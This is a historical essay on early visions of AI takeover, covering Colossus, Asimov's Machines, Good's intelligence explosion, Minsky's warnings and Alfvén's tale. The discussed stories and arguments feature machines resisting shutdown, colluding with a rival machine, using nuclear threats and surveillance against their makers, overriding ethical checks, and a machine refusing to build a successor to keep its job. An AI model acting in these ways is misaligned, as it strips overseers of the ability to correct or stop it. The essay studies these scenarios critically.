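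This was a common view at the time. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told *Fortune* readers that a computer's conclusions were "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". That is true, but the programmer may not know what those consequences are. *Creative Computing* (1977) notes that someone can write general rules for a learning program without being able to foresee their effects after millions of operations. Samuel knew every rule in his program and still couldn't predict its moves well enough to beat it.

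Samuel was right that computers have no magical will, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on one. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" support Wiener's case, because a programmer may never have thought of them. Asimov's engineers put in a rule against harming people, and the Machines still planned to ruin the canal engineer's career. Samuel's description is even harder to apply to a current AI model, because its developers specify how it learns but not the resulting weights.

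Samuel had a stronger point about responsibility. People choose a machine's goal and decide what to connect it to, so blaming the machine can excuse them too easily. He didn't change his mind about Wiener's fears. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments for the editor of Wiener's collected papers, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. Twenty years without a disaster is weak evidence for that judgment, because few computers in those years had the authority to make important decisions. Samuel expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought were beyond them, and remarked that Wiener would have worried even more if he had foreseen this.

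### Five answers for Asimov's Machines

Asimov gives each of the four regions its own Machine, though the four behave as one. He doesn't name the cities or describe the buildings that house them, and no character suggests going to one and cutting off its electricity. Their location hardly matters, because their power comes from people's habit of following their instructions.

Asimov's Machines gain power through delegation, which the AI researcher Marvin Minsky also described in a 1970 interview. Nobody gives the Machines authority over the Society for Humanity, but they already have it because deciding which factories to build and how much each should produce also determines, in effect, whose career will prosper.

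People could physically take that power back by switching the Machines off, but they would then have to feed billions of people without them, and Byerley expects that the regions would return to fighting for power. A smaller correction would also be difficult, because nobody can tell a deliberate error from an ordinary one. The problem resembles the ataxia in Wiener's 1960 paper, except that speed is not the obstacle, since Byerley has months to act and still doesn't know whether he should.

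The Machines follow the First Law, and the story is mild only because the law works. The plant manager finds another job because the Machines must do as little harm as possible. But they could gain and keep power without the law, because people would rely just as much on a planning computer that gave good advice for some other reason, and would be no better at checking it. The modern theory of gradual disempowerment starts from a similar reliance, but it assumes no First Law and requires no secret plan.

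## Colossus, 1966, the defence computer that cannot be switched off

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), people deliberately build a defence computer that nobody can switch off, and soon want to switch it off. People could switch off Asimov's Machines, but have good reasons not to. The novel is the fullest early account of a takeover by a single computer. Joseph Sargent's film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), keeps most of the plot but changes several events.

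### From the President's broadcast to World Control

The novel seems to be set in the 1990s, in a country called the United States of North America. The scientist Charles Forbin has finished Colossus, a computer that will collect intelligence, decide whether an enemy is about to attack and, if so, fire nuclear missiles. The President announces in a broadcast that the nation's defence "has been the responsibility of a machine" since eight o'clock that morning (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1967), so the public hears of the handover only after it has happened. The President also plans to cut the armed forces by more than two-thirds, so a later government that wanted to take defence back from Colossus would have to rebuild them first.

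The film's President gives his reasons at more length, in a speech that the blog Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020) transcribes. He says that everyone makes mistakes, but "that is just what man can no longer afford". He also says that Colossus can absorb more knowledge than the greatest genius, feels no fear, hate or envy, and cannot act unless there is a threat.

Colossus lies deep inside the Rocky Mountains, where no one can touch it. In the film it has its own nuclear reactor, and a belt of deadly radiation surrounds it. Its staff work in a separate programming office, where its messages arrive by teletype, an electric typewriter that prints text sent over a wire.

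Almost at once, Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, called Guardian, which the CIA had missed. It then asks for a direct line to Guardian. In the film, Forbin first suspects a prank by his own team, because nobody programmed the machine to ask for anything. He refuses and tells Colossus not to repeat the message, which it would otherwise do every half hour. When half an hour passes in silence, the team decides that people are still in charge. The silence is weak evidence of that, since Colossus loses little by waiting. The President soon approves the line anyway to find out what the Soviet machine can do.

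The two machines begin with simple arithmetic, quickly reach mathematics that no human understands, and then invent a language that nobody else can read. Both governments worry about their military secrets, so they agree to cut the link at the same moment. Colossus and Guardian demand that the governments restore it. The Americans in the film refuse, arguing that if they give way now, it will be "ten times, twenty times harder" to stand firm later.

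Colossus then fires a missile at the Soviet Union, and Guardian fires one at Texas. The machines won't defend either target until people restore the link. The leaders give in, but thousands die. In the film, Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, while the other destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. The Soviet government blames the destruction on a meteorite.

From then on, the two machines act as one and give orders to both governments. They watch Forbin through cameras and microphones and have his Soviet counterpart killed. In the film, Colossus calls itself the voice of World Control and offers humanity "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead". It promises to end war and lead people into a new age if they obey.

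### Why anyone would leave out the off switch

A deterrent works only if the enemy believes it will be used. Suppose the Soviet Union is considering a surprise attack. It would gain G by destroying its rival and lose L if the rival fired back, and it thinks the probability of retaliation is r. Attacking makes sense only if G is greater than r × L. The defender can't easily change G, and L is already enormous, but the defender can try to bring r close to 1.

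An off switch lowers r in two ways. Once enemy missiles are on their way, firing back will save hardly anyone, so a president who can still cancel the reply has a strong reason to do so, and the enemy knows this. The enemy might also get at the switch through sabotage, bribery or threats against the person who holds it. A machine without a switch has neither weakness. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the general principle in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Giving up the ability to back down, as a general does by burning the bridge behind his own army, can make a threat more believable.

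The enemy also has to know about the commitment. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that nobody can stop but has not yet announced it, so it deters no one. Jones's President avoids this mistake by announcing Colossus to the world.

SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones*, a 2015 review, notes that safeguards would have made Colossus vulnerable, and calls this explanation plausible "but not great". That seems fair, because nuclear war is so destructive that r can be far below 1 and still deter an attack. If L is 100 times G, even a 2 percent chance of retaliation should deter a rational enemy. Removing the switch helps mainly against an enemy who hopes to push r almost to zero, for example by killing the president in the first few minutes.

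By 1966 the United States had another answer to that problem. Its missile submarines, on patrol since 1960, were so hard to find that they could survive a surprise attack and fire back. The president could therefore make retaliation likely without handing the decision to a machine. The armed forces had also begun to fit some nuclear weapons with locks that opened only with a code, which gave people more control over them. Jones's government has a rational argument for leaving out the switch, but it also has safer ways to get most of the benefit.

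Because nobody can switch Colossus off, nobody can stop its mistakes either. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of an error that someone would need to stop, the chance of at least one such error in 50 years is about 40 percent. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm. An officer in his position could not overrule Colossus.

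The argument also justifies much less than Forbin's government builds. It supports only automatic retaliation after an attack, which a fairly simple device could carry out in a way everyone could predict. Colossus also decides what counts as a threat, and it learns. According to Sci-Fi Film Fiesta, the film's scientists find that its computing power has grown about two-hundredfold since activation, and that the only section not working as expected is the one that simulates human learning. They have committed their country to decisions they cannot predict. Wiener had warned that a learning machine might "change without notice", which is a good reason to keep a way of stopping it.

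Colossus can even turn the commitment against its owners. Its threats are believable because, as the President promised, it has no fear and nobody can stop it. The President's own decision to stand firm lasts only until the missiles are in the air, and Colossus exploits his ability to back down.

### One mountain, one teletype, one switch-on

Jones's picture of the machine clearly comes from the computers of the 1960s. People then expected a more powerful computer to be bigger, as the film blog Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2024) observes. The film-makers had to invent little of the equipment, because Control Data Corporation, a maker of large computers, supplied $4.8 million worth for free, with its name in plain view.

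Colossus needs its armour because it occupies a single site. An enemy could destroy it with one well-aimed bomb, so its builders have to put it under a mountain. A current AI model could get similar protection from copies in several data centres. SFFWorld suggests that Colossus would do more damage on the internet than as a physical object. It would be harder to find there, but being easy to find doesn't weaken Colossus much. In the film, Forbin exploits its immobility by flying to Rome to meet Guardian's designer in secret. Colossus and Guardian threaten Moscow with a missile, so Soviet agents shoot the designer before he can talk to Forbin.

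Colossus is less isolated than its teletype suggests. Forbin's staff read its messages on paper, as mainframe operators read a printout, but the film's version monitors radio, television and satellite transmissions through more than 100,000 remote sensors and communication devices. It gets a voice only late in the story. A current model can converse with its users from the start, so they might notice odd behaviour sooner, or trust it more quickly.

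Colossus also gains its main source of power when it is activated. This matched how mainframes worked, since they did little useful work until their builders had finished them and switched them on. The developer of a current model can release it to a few users, watch what it does and add permissions later. That gives people more chances to notice trouble, but they may never have a single decision to oppose that is as obvious as the President's decision to activate Colossus.

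### Rival governments and cooperating machines

Forbin's government hands over its missiles because it fears a Soviet attack and thinks a machine will judge the danger faster and more calmly than people can. The size of the computer has little to do with it. The government isn't racing against Guardian, because it doesn't know that Guardian exists. But the Soviet government has separately made the same decision, and each side would now find it dangerous to return to slower human decisions unless the other did too. Rivalry also causes the next mistake, since the President approves the link because he wants to learn about the Soviet machine.

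The merger is probably Jones's best idea. Colossus and Guardian have almost the same task, protecting a country from nuclear attack, and the surest way for both to succeed is to agree not to attack each other. The people who might break the agreement then become the main danger. Planners might miss this if they expect two enemy machines to keep each other in check, as two enemy governments do. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, American and Chinese AI systems make a similar deal.

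The alliance also means that neither machine has to begin by firing at the country it is supposed to protect, because Colossus can threaten the Soviet Union and Guardian can threaten the United States. Even when Colossus destroys Los Angeles near the end of the novel, it uses a Soviet missile. The least convincing part is how quickly the machines come to trust each other. A defence computer should be alert to deception, and exchanging brilliant mathematics doesn't prove that the other machine will keep an agreement.

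The officials' mistake doesn't depend on the hardware either. In the novel, Forbin tells the President that he has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but the President dismisses them and Forbin delivers the machine anyway. When a colleague suggests banning *Frankenstein* for scientists, Forbin replies that it should be required reading for everyone else (Dellinger, 2019, *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*).

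The film leaves out most of these doubts, and Forbin assures the public that Colossus is incapable of creative thought. *Colossus*, a film commentary on a University of Southern California website, calls the lack of doubt strange and the whole premise implausible. This objection is stronger against the film than against Jones's novel, where the President is eager to be rid of a terrible responsibility and hears Forbin's warning only after the country has spent ten years on the project. An official in that position could easily dismiss the warning as last-minute nerves.

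Three other stories from these years vary the idea of a single powerful computer. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the United States, Russia and China each build a computer to manage a war that has become too complicated for people, and the machines become a single mind called AM. It kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. Ellison adds hatred as a motive, so AM has no use for obedience or peace. Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) adds a gradual route to power. The authorities on the Moon keep giving one computer more equipment and more jobs until it becomes conscious, by which time it already controls the telephones and the air supply. A technician names it Mike, and it joins willing human allies, the colonists, in winning independence from Earth. In the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), a computer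 called M-5 controls a starship during a war game, attacks the other ships with real weapons and defends itself when the crew try to disconnect it. The episode adds a designer who tries to stop people switching the machine off. Richard Daystrom has modelled M-5 on his own mind and, as Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek notes, does his utmost to protect it.

### The five questions

Colossus starts out inside one mountain. After merging with Guardian, it also has Guardian's site in the Soviet Union, and it orders people to build a larger computer on the Isle of Wight in the novel, or in the film on Crete, where 500,000 people have to leave their homes. Speculiction's *Review of Colossus by D.F. Jones* (2026) points out that a computer the size of a city is no longer so far-fetched.

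The best-known story of a single computer in control begins with two computers, which become one ruler by cooperating. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes the pair at the end of the film as a single entity that is likely to stay in charge.

A government first gives Colossus control of its missiles, and Colossus then gets nearly everything else by threatening to use them. It can't do physical work itself, so to avoid a nuclear explosion, people install its cameras, maintain its warheads and shoot its opponents. Colossus needs direct control of only the missiles, as long as everyone fears them enough.

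People can't take back control because they can't reach the machine or survive its punishment. Forbin realises that the missiles are the weak point, since Colossus relies on people to service them. He passes off his colleague Cleo Markham as his mistress and persuades Colossus that he needs regular privacy with her. She carries messages to the resistance. In the film, American and Soviet technicians plan to replace every missile's trigger with a dummy over three years. Then Colossus orders them to aim the missiles at other countries, which gives them an excuse to work on the weapons sooner.

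But Colossus has noticed the sabotage and explodes two warheads in their silos during its worldwide broadcast. It also detects an attempt to overload it with a modified test program and has the programmers responsible shot. The sabotage is a sensible substitute for an off switch, but it fails because it takes months or years to carry out and Colossus is watching the conspirators.

People may eventually keep Colossus running for reasons other than fear. In the film's closing speech, quoted in *Evil AI @ The Movies*, Colossus predicts that people will defend it out of "the most enduring trait in man: self-interest". Forbin says he will never love it, but the novel ends with his "Never!" turning into "Never?" In the first sequel, Dellinger explains, a religious sect worships Colossus, and the resistance disables it only with help from Martians. The Martians then threaten Earth, and Forbin and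 a colleague secretly work to restart the machine. People now have their own reason to want Colossus running, as they do with Asimov's Machines.

Colossus is driven mainly by the job its makers gave it, which is to prevent war. People with nuclear weapons are the most likely cause of a war, so taking the weapons away from them is an effective way to do that job. A larger computer and complete surveillance would help too. Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" fits most of the machine's actions well, because they follow from a goal that the programmers chose without seeing where it would lead. These actions would make sense even if Colossus had no ambitions of its own, though the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that it develops some, and its demand for love does sound like one.

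## Good's and Minsky's warnings, 1965–1970

Four years before Jones's novel described the merger of Colossus and Guardian, the British statistician I. J. Good suggested that real machines might merge. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that America and Russia had each built a machine that could outdo human scientists. He thought the machines might hold a summit conference by satellite, and presumed they would decide to connect themselves into one. Although the merger in Jones's novel starts a dictatorship, Good called it "a possible route to world government" and welcomed it as a way for the machines to avoid a conflict.

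Good had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the war. He and Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI group at MIT, were among the few scientists of the 1960s who wrote about what might happen once machines could improve machines. Minsky also told a journalist why people might not switch off a machine they could easily reach. Jones had avoided that question by putting Colossus under a mountain.

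### An argument from machine design

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

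A book extract on Gizmodo calls this "a simple and elegant proof". The first half comes close to a proof, because a machine that beats everyone at everything intellectual must also beat them at design. The explosion needs a further premise about how much each machine improves on the last. If every machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, ability grows more than a hundredfold after 50 generations. But if improvements get harder to find and each gain is half the one before (10 percent, 5, 2.5 and so on), ability levels off about 21 percent above its starting point, however many generations follow. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, which is too strong. Building a better design also takes money, parts and a factory, which a machine can't get immediately through intelligence alone.

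The argument doesn't show that people can build the first machine either. Good had defended that claim separately in 1962. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms, so he thought the hard part might be matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine as capable as a baby would then cost many times more than the lizard-level machine, and one as capable as a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

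B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a person, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but guessed that one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent.

Most of the danger lies in Good's condition that the machine must be docile. If people need the machine to tell them how to control it, they have to trust its advice before they know how to control it. Good had been more direct in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the explosion could lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that people must give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Wiener gave much the same warning at about that time.

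Good also considered a selfish machine, from a science-fiction story he had read, that refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He proposed letting such a machine improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment. This would produce a better machine, but also give more power to one that had already put its own interests first.

Good still wanted people to build an ultraintelligent machine soon, and opened the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on it. One estimate had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more. Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but added that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant. In *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quoted Good's remark that people had played with fire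 before, and that it had helped "keep the other animals at bay", but replied that this time people might be the other animals.

### One machine, with a computer as an accessory

Good wrote about a single machine partly because one was enough for his argument. He called it the "first" ultraintelligent machine and expected such machines to design all the later ones. Cost was probably another reason, since funding even one machine looked difficult. He calculated that simulating every neuron in a person, at $10 each, would cost about $100 billion. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise until the machine existed.

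In Good's 1962 chapter, the number of machines hardly matters. Machines could save money by communicating directly and acting as one, while a human committee has to rely on slow speech. He thought that if the machines were linked closely enough, whether they counted as one or several would be "a matter of definition". He presumed that they would form a hierarchy, the arrangement that also finally worked for Lin's coding agents at Cursor. Because rival machines might come into conflict, he also thought there should eventually be a single "oracle" controlled by the United Nations.

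Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of parts working simultaneously, rather than a mainframe. By his figures, the human cortex has about five billion neurons. Computers might soon send pulses a million times as fast as the brain does, but they did few things at once, while the brain does a huge number. He expected the machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. It would also have a large ordinary computer and a big store of information "at its beck and call", since these would add little to the total cost.

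Good suggested connecting the artificial neurons by radio. Each would have a tiny transmitter and receiver, and two neurons on nearly the same frequency would be connected. More accurate tuning would strengthen the connection, so the machine would learn by improving its tuning. He admitted that a machine made of reliable parts might need less parallel work, since the brain may need many neurons to compensate for their unreliability.

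Good anticipated roughly how a powerful AI system would learn, but he still imagined one large, expensive machine. Like a current AI model, it would get its abilities from trained connection strengths, but these would be the settings of physical radios rather than numbers in a file. To make a second machine, someone would have to buy all the parts again and then tune or teach them. The radios' range would also be short compared with the size of the whole machine, so it would presumably stand in one place.

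### Programs that rewrite themselves

In 1961, Minsky predicted an era "strongly influenced, and quite possibly dominated" by problem-solving machines (quoted in *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, American Scientist, 2012). In September 1966, he explained in *Scientific American* how this might begin. The magazine reprinted the passage 50 years later in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*.

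Minsky wrote that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had some understanding of how it solves problems and some way to recognise an improvement. He saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't have both. The programs of the time could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, but he expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once a program had a genuine capacity for self-improvement.

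Samuel's checkers program couldn't redesign its own method of learning, even though winning or losing gave it a clear test of success. Redesign is harder still for general problem-solving, which has no final score to check a new method against.

Minsky's version requires less than Good's. The program has to understand a program as complicated as itself, but it doesn't have to surpass people at everything. A rewritten program can also run on the same computer, so nobody has to build a new machine for each generation. Minsky's process could therefore start earlier and move faster, at least until the hardware became the limit.

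He did not claim to know whether people could keep "some sort of control of the machines, assuming that we would want to". Clarke found the last few words ominous, and thought that hardly any studies of the social effects of computers had faced up to the problem. He thought this was partly because people had heard so many stories about computers sending out legal threats over debts of $0.00 that they felt safe.

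Minsky later gave a practical reason why people might build self-improving machines despite the danger. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982), he admitted that giving a machine the insight to change itself "might not be so wise". But a robot on a long and important task needs to know what it can and can't do, and a program that solves new kinds of problems may need to understand how it solves old ones. If so, developers who only wanted a more reliable machine would be working towards one that could rewrite itself.

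### Delegation in *Life* magazine

The best-known version of Minsky's warning is in Darrach's article about the robot Shakey, which *Life* published on 20 November 1970. It contains the often-quoted line that people would survive at the computers' "sufferance", meaning only for as long as the computers allowed it. In the article, people themselves hand power to the computers, although the line suggests a robot revolt when quoted out of context.

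Darrach began with society's existing dependence on computers. If someone disconnected them, he wrote, the telephone and power grids, the airlines, the mail, food distribution and the big government bureaucracies would all break down completely. That was probably an exaggeration in 1970, when many offices still had staff who remembered how to do the work on paper. But dependence was growing, and doctors were starting to rely on computers for diagnosis and for care after operations.

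AI experts expected economic planners in business and government, struggling with growing complexity, to gradually give computers almost complete control of the national economy and perhaps the world economy. They thought the Defense Department might be "forced more and more to surrender human direction" of military policy, because machines would plan more cheaply and react faster. They also expected diplomats to rely on computers that predicted Soviet policy by simulating the whole Soviet state, including any computers in power there.

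Jones's President gives Colossus its power in one morning, whereas Darrach's account has no single handover. Each group of officials has a sensible reason for giving up its own part of the work. The Defense Department's reason gets stronger if the Soviet Union does the same, as with Colossus and Guardian.

The computers could be dangerous without hating anyone. Engineers could program a powerful computer to test its important decisions for their value to human beings, but a computer that can write programs could presumably write one that overrides the test. Darrach called this a matter of "computer creativity overcoming external restraints", not malice. To have a reason to override the test, the computer would need some goal that the test obstructed. Darrach's example is a machine that ranks its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Similarly, a computer told to keep the economy efficient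 might treat a costly safety rule as an obstacle.

Darrach reported that the larger computers of 1970 were already difficult to monitor and that future ones might be far too complex to keep track of, so people might not notice a problem in time. Minsky also worried about computers designing better computers, and told Darrach that "the spiral could get out of control".

Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert wanted researchers to solve the control problem before anyone put computers in charge of essential systems. Minsky said he had warned the Pentagon, which funded most AI research, "again and again". The advice is sensible but hard to follow when the handover is gradual, because no one can identify the day when a computer goes from advising a planning office to running it.

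### Why not unplug it?

When Darrach asked why people couldn't just switch the computer off, Minsky gave two reasons they would be afraid to, even though the switch would work. He said that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy "is like cutting off its food supply". He also said that the Russians were only about three years behind in AI and, if the Americans switched off their system, "would have us at their mercy".

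The problem gets worse with time. Let D be the damage from a shutdown, H the harm if the machine really is out of control, and p the probability that it is. A shutdown makes sense only if p × H is greater than D. If H is ten times D, officials should act as soon as p is above 10 percent. If they then delegate more work and D doubles while H stays the same, they should wait until p is above 20 percent. By then the machine is also harder to monitor, so the stronger evidence they need is harder to get.

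A government can keep D low by maintaining a fallback, such as trained staff or a simpler system. The fallback has to work differently from the main system. SAGE's direction centres had spare computers in case of a breakdown, but a second computer running the same program would make the same bad decisions. Maintaining a fallback also costs money every year, even when nothing goes wrong, and officials who delegated their work to save money would be tempted to cut this expense too. Minsky's first reason therefore still holds despite the objection, though a determined government could weaken it.

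Minsky's second reason mixes two kinds of pause. A country that pauses AI research loses part of its lead, and a three-year lead would leave room for a short pause. A country that switches off the computer running its defences is exposed at once, even to an enemy with ordinary missiles and no advanced AI. Minsky was talking about the second case, so the three-year gap matters less than he suggested. Two countries with the same problem could agree to switch off together, but each would have to be certain that the other had done it.

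Some people might not want to switch the machine off. Darrach went to see Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, looking for reassurance. Quillian hoped that people and machines would work together without conflict, but if he had to choose a side, his loyalty would go to "intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise".

### The forecast and the quotations

According to Darrach, Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "from three to eight years", or by 1978 at the latest. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable powers a few months after that. The other researchers Darrach consulted all agreed that such a machine would come, but many called the timetable a little wishful, and a common estimate was 15 years, or 1985.

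Both dates passed without such a machine. The Shakey project ended in 1972 because it lost its funding, and Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues acknowledge in *Shakey* (2017) that the robot never reached its builders' original aims. Good had guessed 1978 in his 1962 chapter, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century. By 1982 Minsky believed human-level machines were "a long time" away, because ordinary common sense had turned out to be harder to program than expert knowledge. A program from 1961 could solve college calculus problems with only about a hundred facts, whereas a child building a toy house has to combine knowledge of shape, balance, space, time and much else.

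Minsky strongly believed that Darrach had misquoted him on the forecast, and he may have been right. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as expecting in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem "within a generation", which is much longer than eight years. Darrach was also careless and excitable. He called Alan Turing "Ronald", and he wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment and basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth. Kuipers and colleagues, who remark that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit", remember a slow robot in half a dozen rooms of painted blocks that probably never covered a kilometre in its whole career.

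But the other researchers' replies suggest that Darrach did have a short forecast to show them. *American Heritage* also quotes Minsky as adding in 1967 that within ten years "computers won't even keep us as pets". Even as a joke, that implies a short timetable. It also closely resembles the end of his warning in *Life*, that if people are lucky, the computers might decide to keep them as pets.

The warning about control is better documented than the date, since Minsky had published the same doubt under his own name in 1966. Readers have to trust Darrach's notes for the reply about unplugging. The passage on delegation is even less direct evidence of his views, because Darrach attributes it to AI experts in general and doesn't quote Minsky. These sourcing problems don't affect the argument about dependence. That argument doesn't require a machine of human intelligence, because switching off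 even a fairly stupid computer would be disruptive if it ran a power grid.

### "A computer" and "the computers"

Darrach's article is unclear about how many machines it describes. Asked why people couldn't just unplug "the thing", Minsky talks about "a system". Darrach then imagines "a computer" that directs the economy or the nuclear defences. In the next lines, Minsky says that "once the computers got control, we might never get it back", and that people would survive at "their" sufferance.

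The plural fits the account of delegation better. Economic planners, generals, diplomats and doctors would presumably use different computers in different buildings, bought at different times. People could then switch off the one that plans strategy and leave the others running, so a shutdown would be much less disruptive than Minsky's comparison with the food supply implies. "The computers" could hold power together only if they cooperated, or if each became so necessary to the others' work that nobody could safely remove one. The article describes neither situation. Good described how machines might join together, but in 1962 he hoped they would.

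Good's first machine is a single object in one place, and greater intelligence alone would not give it control of anything. In 1962 he expected such machines to influence politics and economics through their advice, if the advice was sensible and they came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He was joking, but Asimov's Machines gain influence in much the same way.

Good and Minsky also give different reasons why people might be unable to take power back. In Good's account, people fall so far behind the machine that they depend on it even for instructions on how to control it. In Minsky's scenario in *Life*, people may understand the danger and be able to switch the computers off, but they fear hunger, disorder and the Russians more. Asimov had already described the fear of disorder. Minsky adds a foreign rival, which gives even a country that could survive a shutdown a reason to delay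 one.

Good hoped that people would give the machines the aim of serving human beings, and Minsky feared that a machine's concern for efficiency might outweigh its ethical instructions. For most of the scenario in *Life*, though, the computers need no aims of their own, because people keep handing work over to them, the planners to cope with a complicated economy and the Defense Department to react quickly.

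## Early scenarios without a central machine, and the first runaway program

Alan Turing spoke of "the machines", in the plural, almost twenty years before Darrach's article. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) supposed that people could build machines that think and learn. He expected them to overtake human ability before long, since they would not die and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He said that people should expect them "to take control" at some stage.

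Only a handful of electronic computers existed in 1951, so Turing had no society of machines to observe. He referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a nation has destroyed most of its machinery for fear that machines would evolve into its masters. Turing's remark is brief, and he doesn't explain how the machines would take control, but he gives a reason why several might be more dangerous than one: a machine that can talk to others can learn from their experience as well as its own.

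### Home terminals and a telephone network

In *A Logic Named Joe*, Leinster (1946) imagined something close to the internet. Every home in the story has a "logic", a screen with keys that shows programmes, makes video calls and answers questions. The logics connect to "tanks", buildings full of recorded facts and switching equipment, and the tanks connect to one another across the country.

One logic, which the narrator calls Joe, leaves the factory with a fault too small for any gauge to measure, and the fault lets it make its own plans. Joe wants to give people better service and has no malice or wish to rule anyone. It rearranges the switches in the tank, turns off the censorship circuits, and makes every logic in town offer help with anything. A repairman who asks as a joke how to get rid of his wife receives a recipe for an undetectable poison. A boy learns to forge money, and there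 are 54 more robberies than usual in a day.

The narrator, who repairs logics, tells a technician to shut down the tank. The technician answers that people would have to return to "a kind of civilization we have forgotten how to run", because the tank does the computing for every business and carries every call. Twenty-four years later, Minsky gave much the same reason for not unplugging a computer.

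The narrator ends the trouble without shutting down the tank. He works out that only a logic could have arranged the switches, and asks another logic where to find the one responsible. Logics have to answer accurately, so it gives him the address. He replaces Joe with a spare and stores Joe in his cellar. Although the effects spread across a whole network, their cause is a single machine that can be unplugged.

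Much of the danger in the story also comes from Joe's users. One group asks what weapons would let "Superior Men" take over. A machine that answers every question could help people seize power even if it had no ambitions of its own. Wiener had a similar fear about the governing machine.

In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", engineers link the world's telephone exchanges by satellite, and the combined network, rather than any single machine, becomes a mind. Sources disagree about the story's date, but SFADB, a science-fiction database, lists it in *Playboy* for January 1965. The journalist John Markoff, in a summary quoted in History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"*, compares the network's behaviour to a newborn baby's. It causes chaos around the world as it takes over financial, transport and military systems.

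In Clarke's scenario, nobody designs the mind or decides to put it in charge, so no President is to blame and no single machine can be disconnected to stop it. The weak point is the assumption that intelligence will appear once enough switches are connected. Engineers have since connected billions of devices to the internet, and no intelligence has appeared as a result.

### Alfvén's history of the future

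Hannes Alfvén, a Swedish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1970, wrote a much fuller account of rule by a network. According to Triple Canopy's *The Tale of the Big Computer*, he started it when his daughter asked for a fairy tale for her five-year-old son. The story suited adults better, and a Swedish publisher released it in 1966 under the pseudonym Olof Johannesson. *The Tale of the Big Computer* (Alfvén, 1966) takes the form of a history written in the distant future. The historian admires computers and can't understand why people ever built cities. It is eventually recognisable as a computer itself, which makes its cheerful tone unreliable.

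The historian's main argument is the "Sociological Complexity Theorem". Before computers, the calculations for a three-day weather forecast took more than three days, so the forecast came too late to use. Governments had the same problem, because a response to a change in society helps only if the government understands the change and acts before technology changes society again. In the book, governments take about ten years to respond, five to notice what has happened and five to act, and by then the measures usually do more harm than good.

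Computers shorten R, but in Alfvén's story they also shorten C by speeding up technical and economic change, so anyone who still relies on human judgement falls further behind. The theorem is less convincing as a claim about every society, because people can sometimes fix part of a problem without understanding the whole. For example, a town can repair its water supply without a model of the national economy.

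Alfvén describes the handover in a business in particular detail. Each stage reduces more of the manager's work to a formality, which he then gives up. Computers begin with the bookkeeping and then run the factory. When the manager has three options, a computer calculates the profit from each, and he chooses the largest figure. The computer can easily make that choice itself while he is on holiday. Soon he can't keep up with new machinery and changing prices, so computers take over that work as well. Once computers do a firm's buying, its suppliers need computers to do their selling, because "only a computer could out-talk a computer". Finally, the computers come up with the options as well as choosing among them.

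Schools close because anyone can look things up from home. Computers try criminal cases and print the sentence on a punched card. Laws can become as complicated as anyone likes because no lawyer has to understand them. A convicted person can appeal only by finding a mistake in miles of computer tape.

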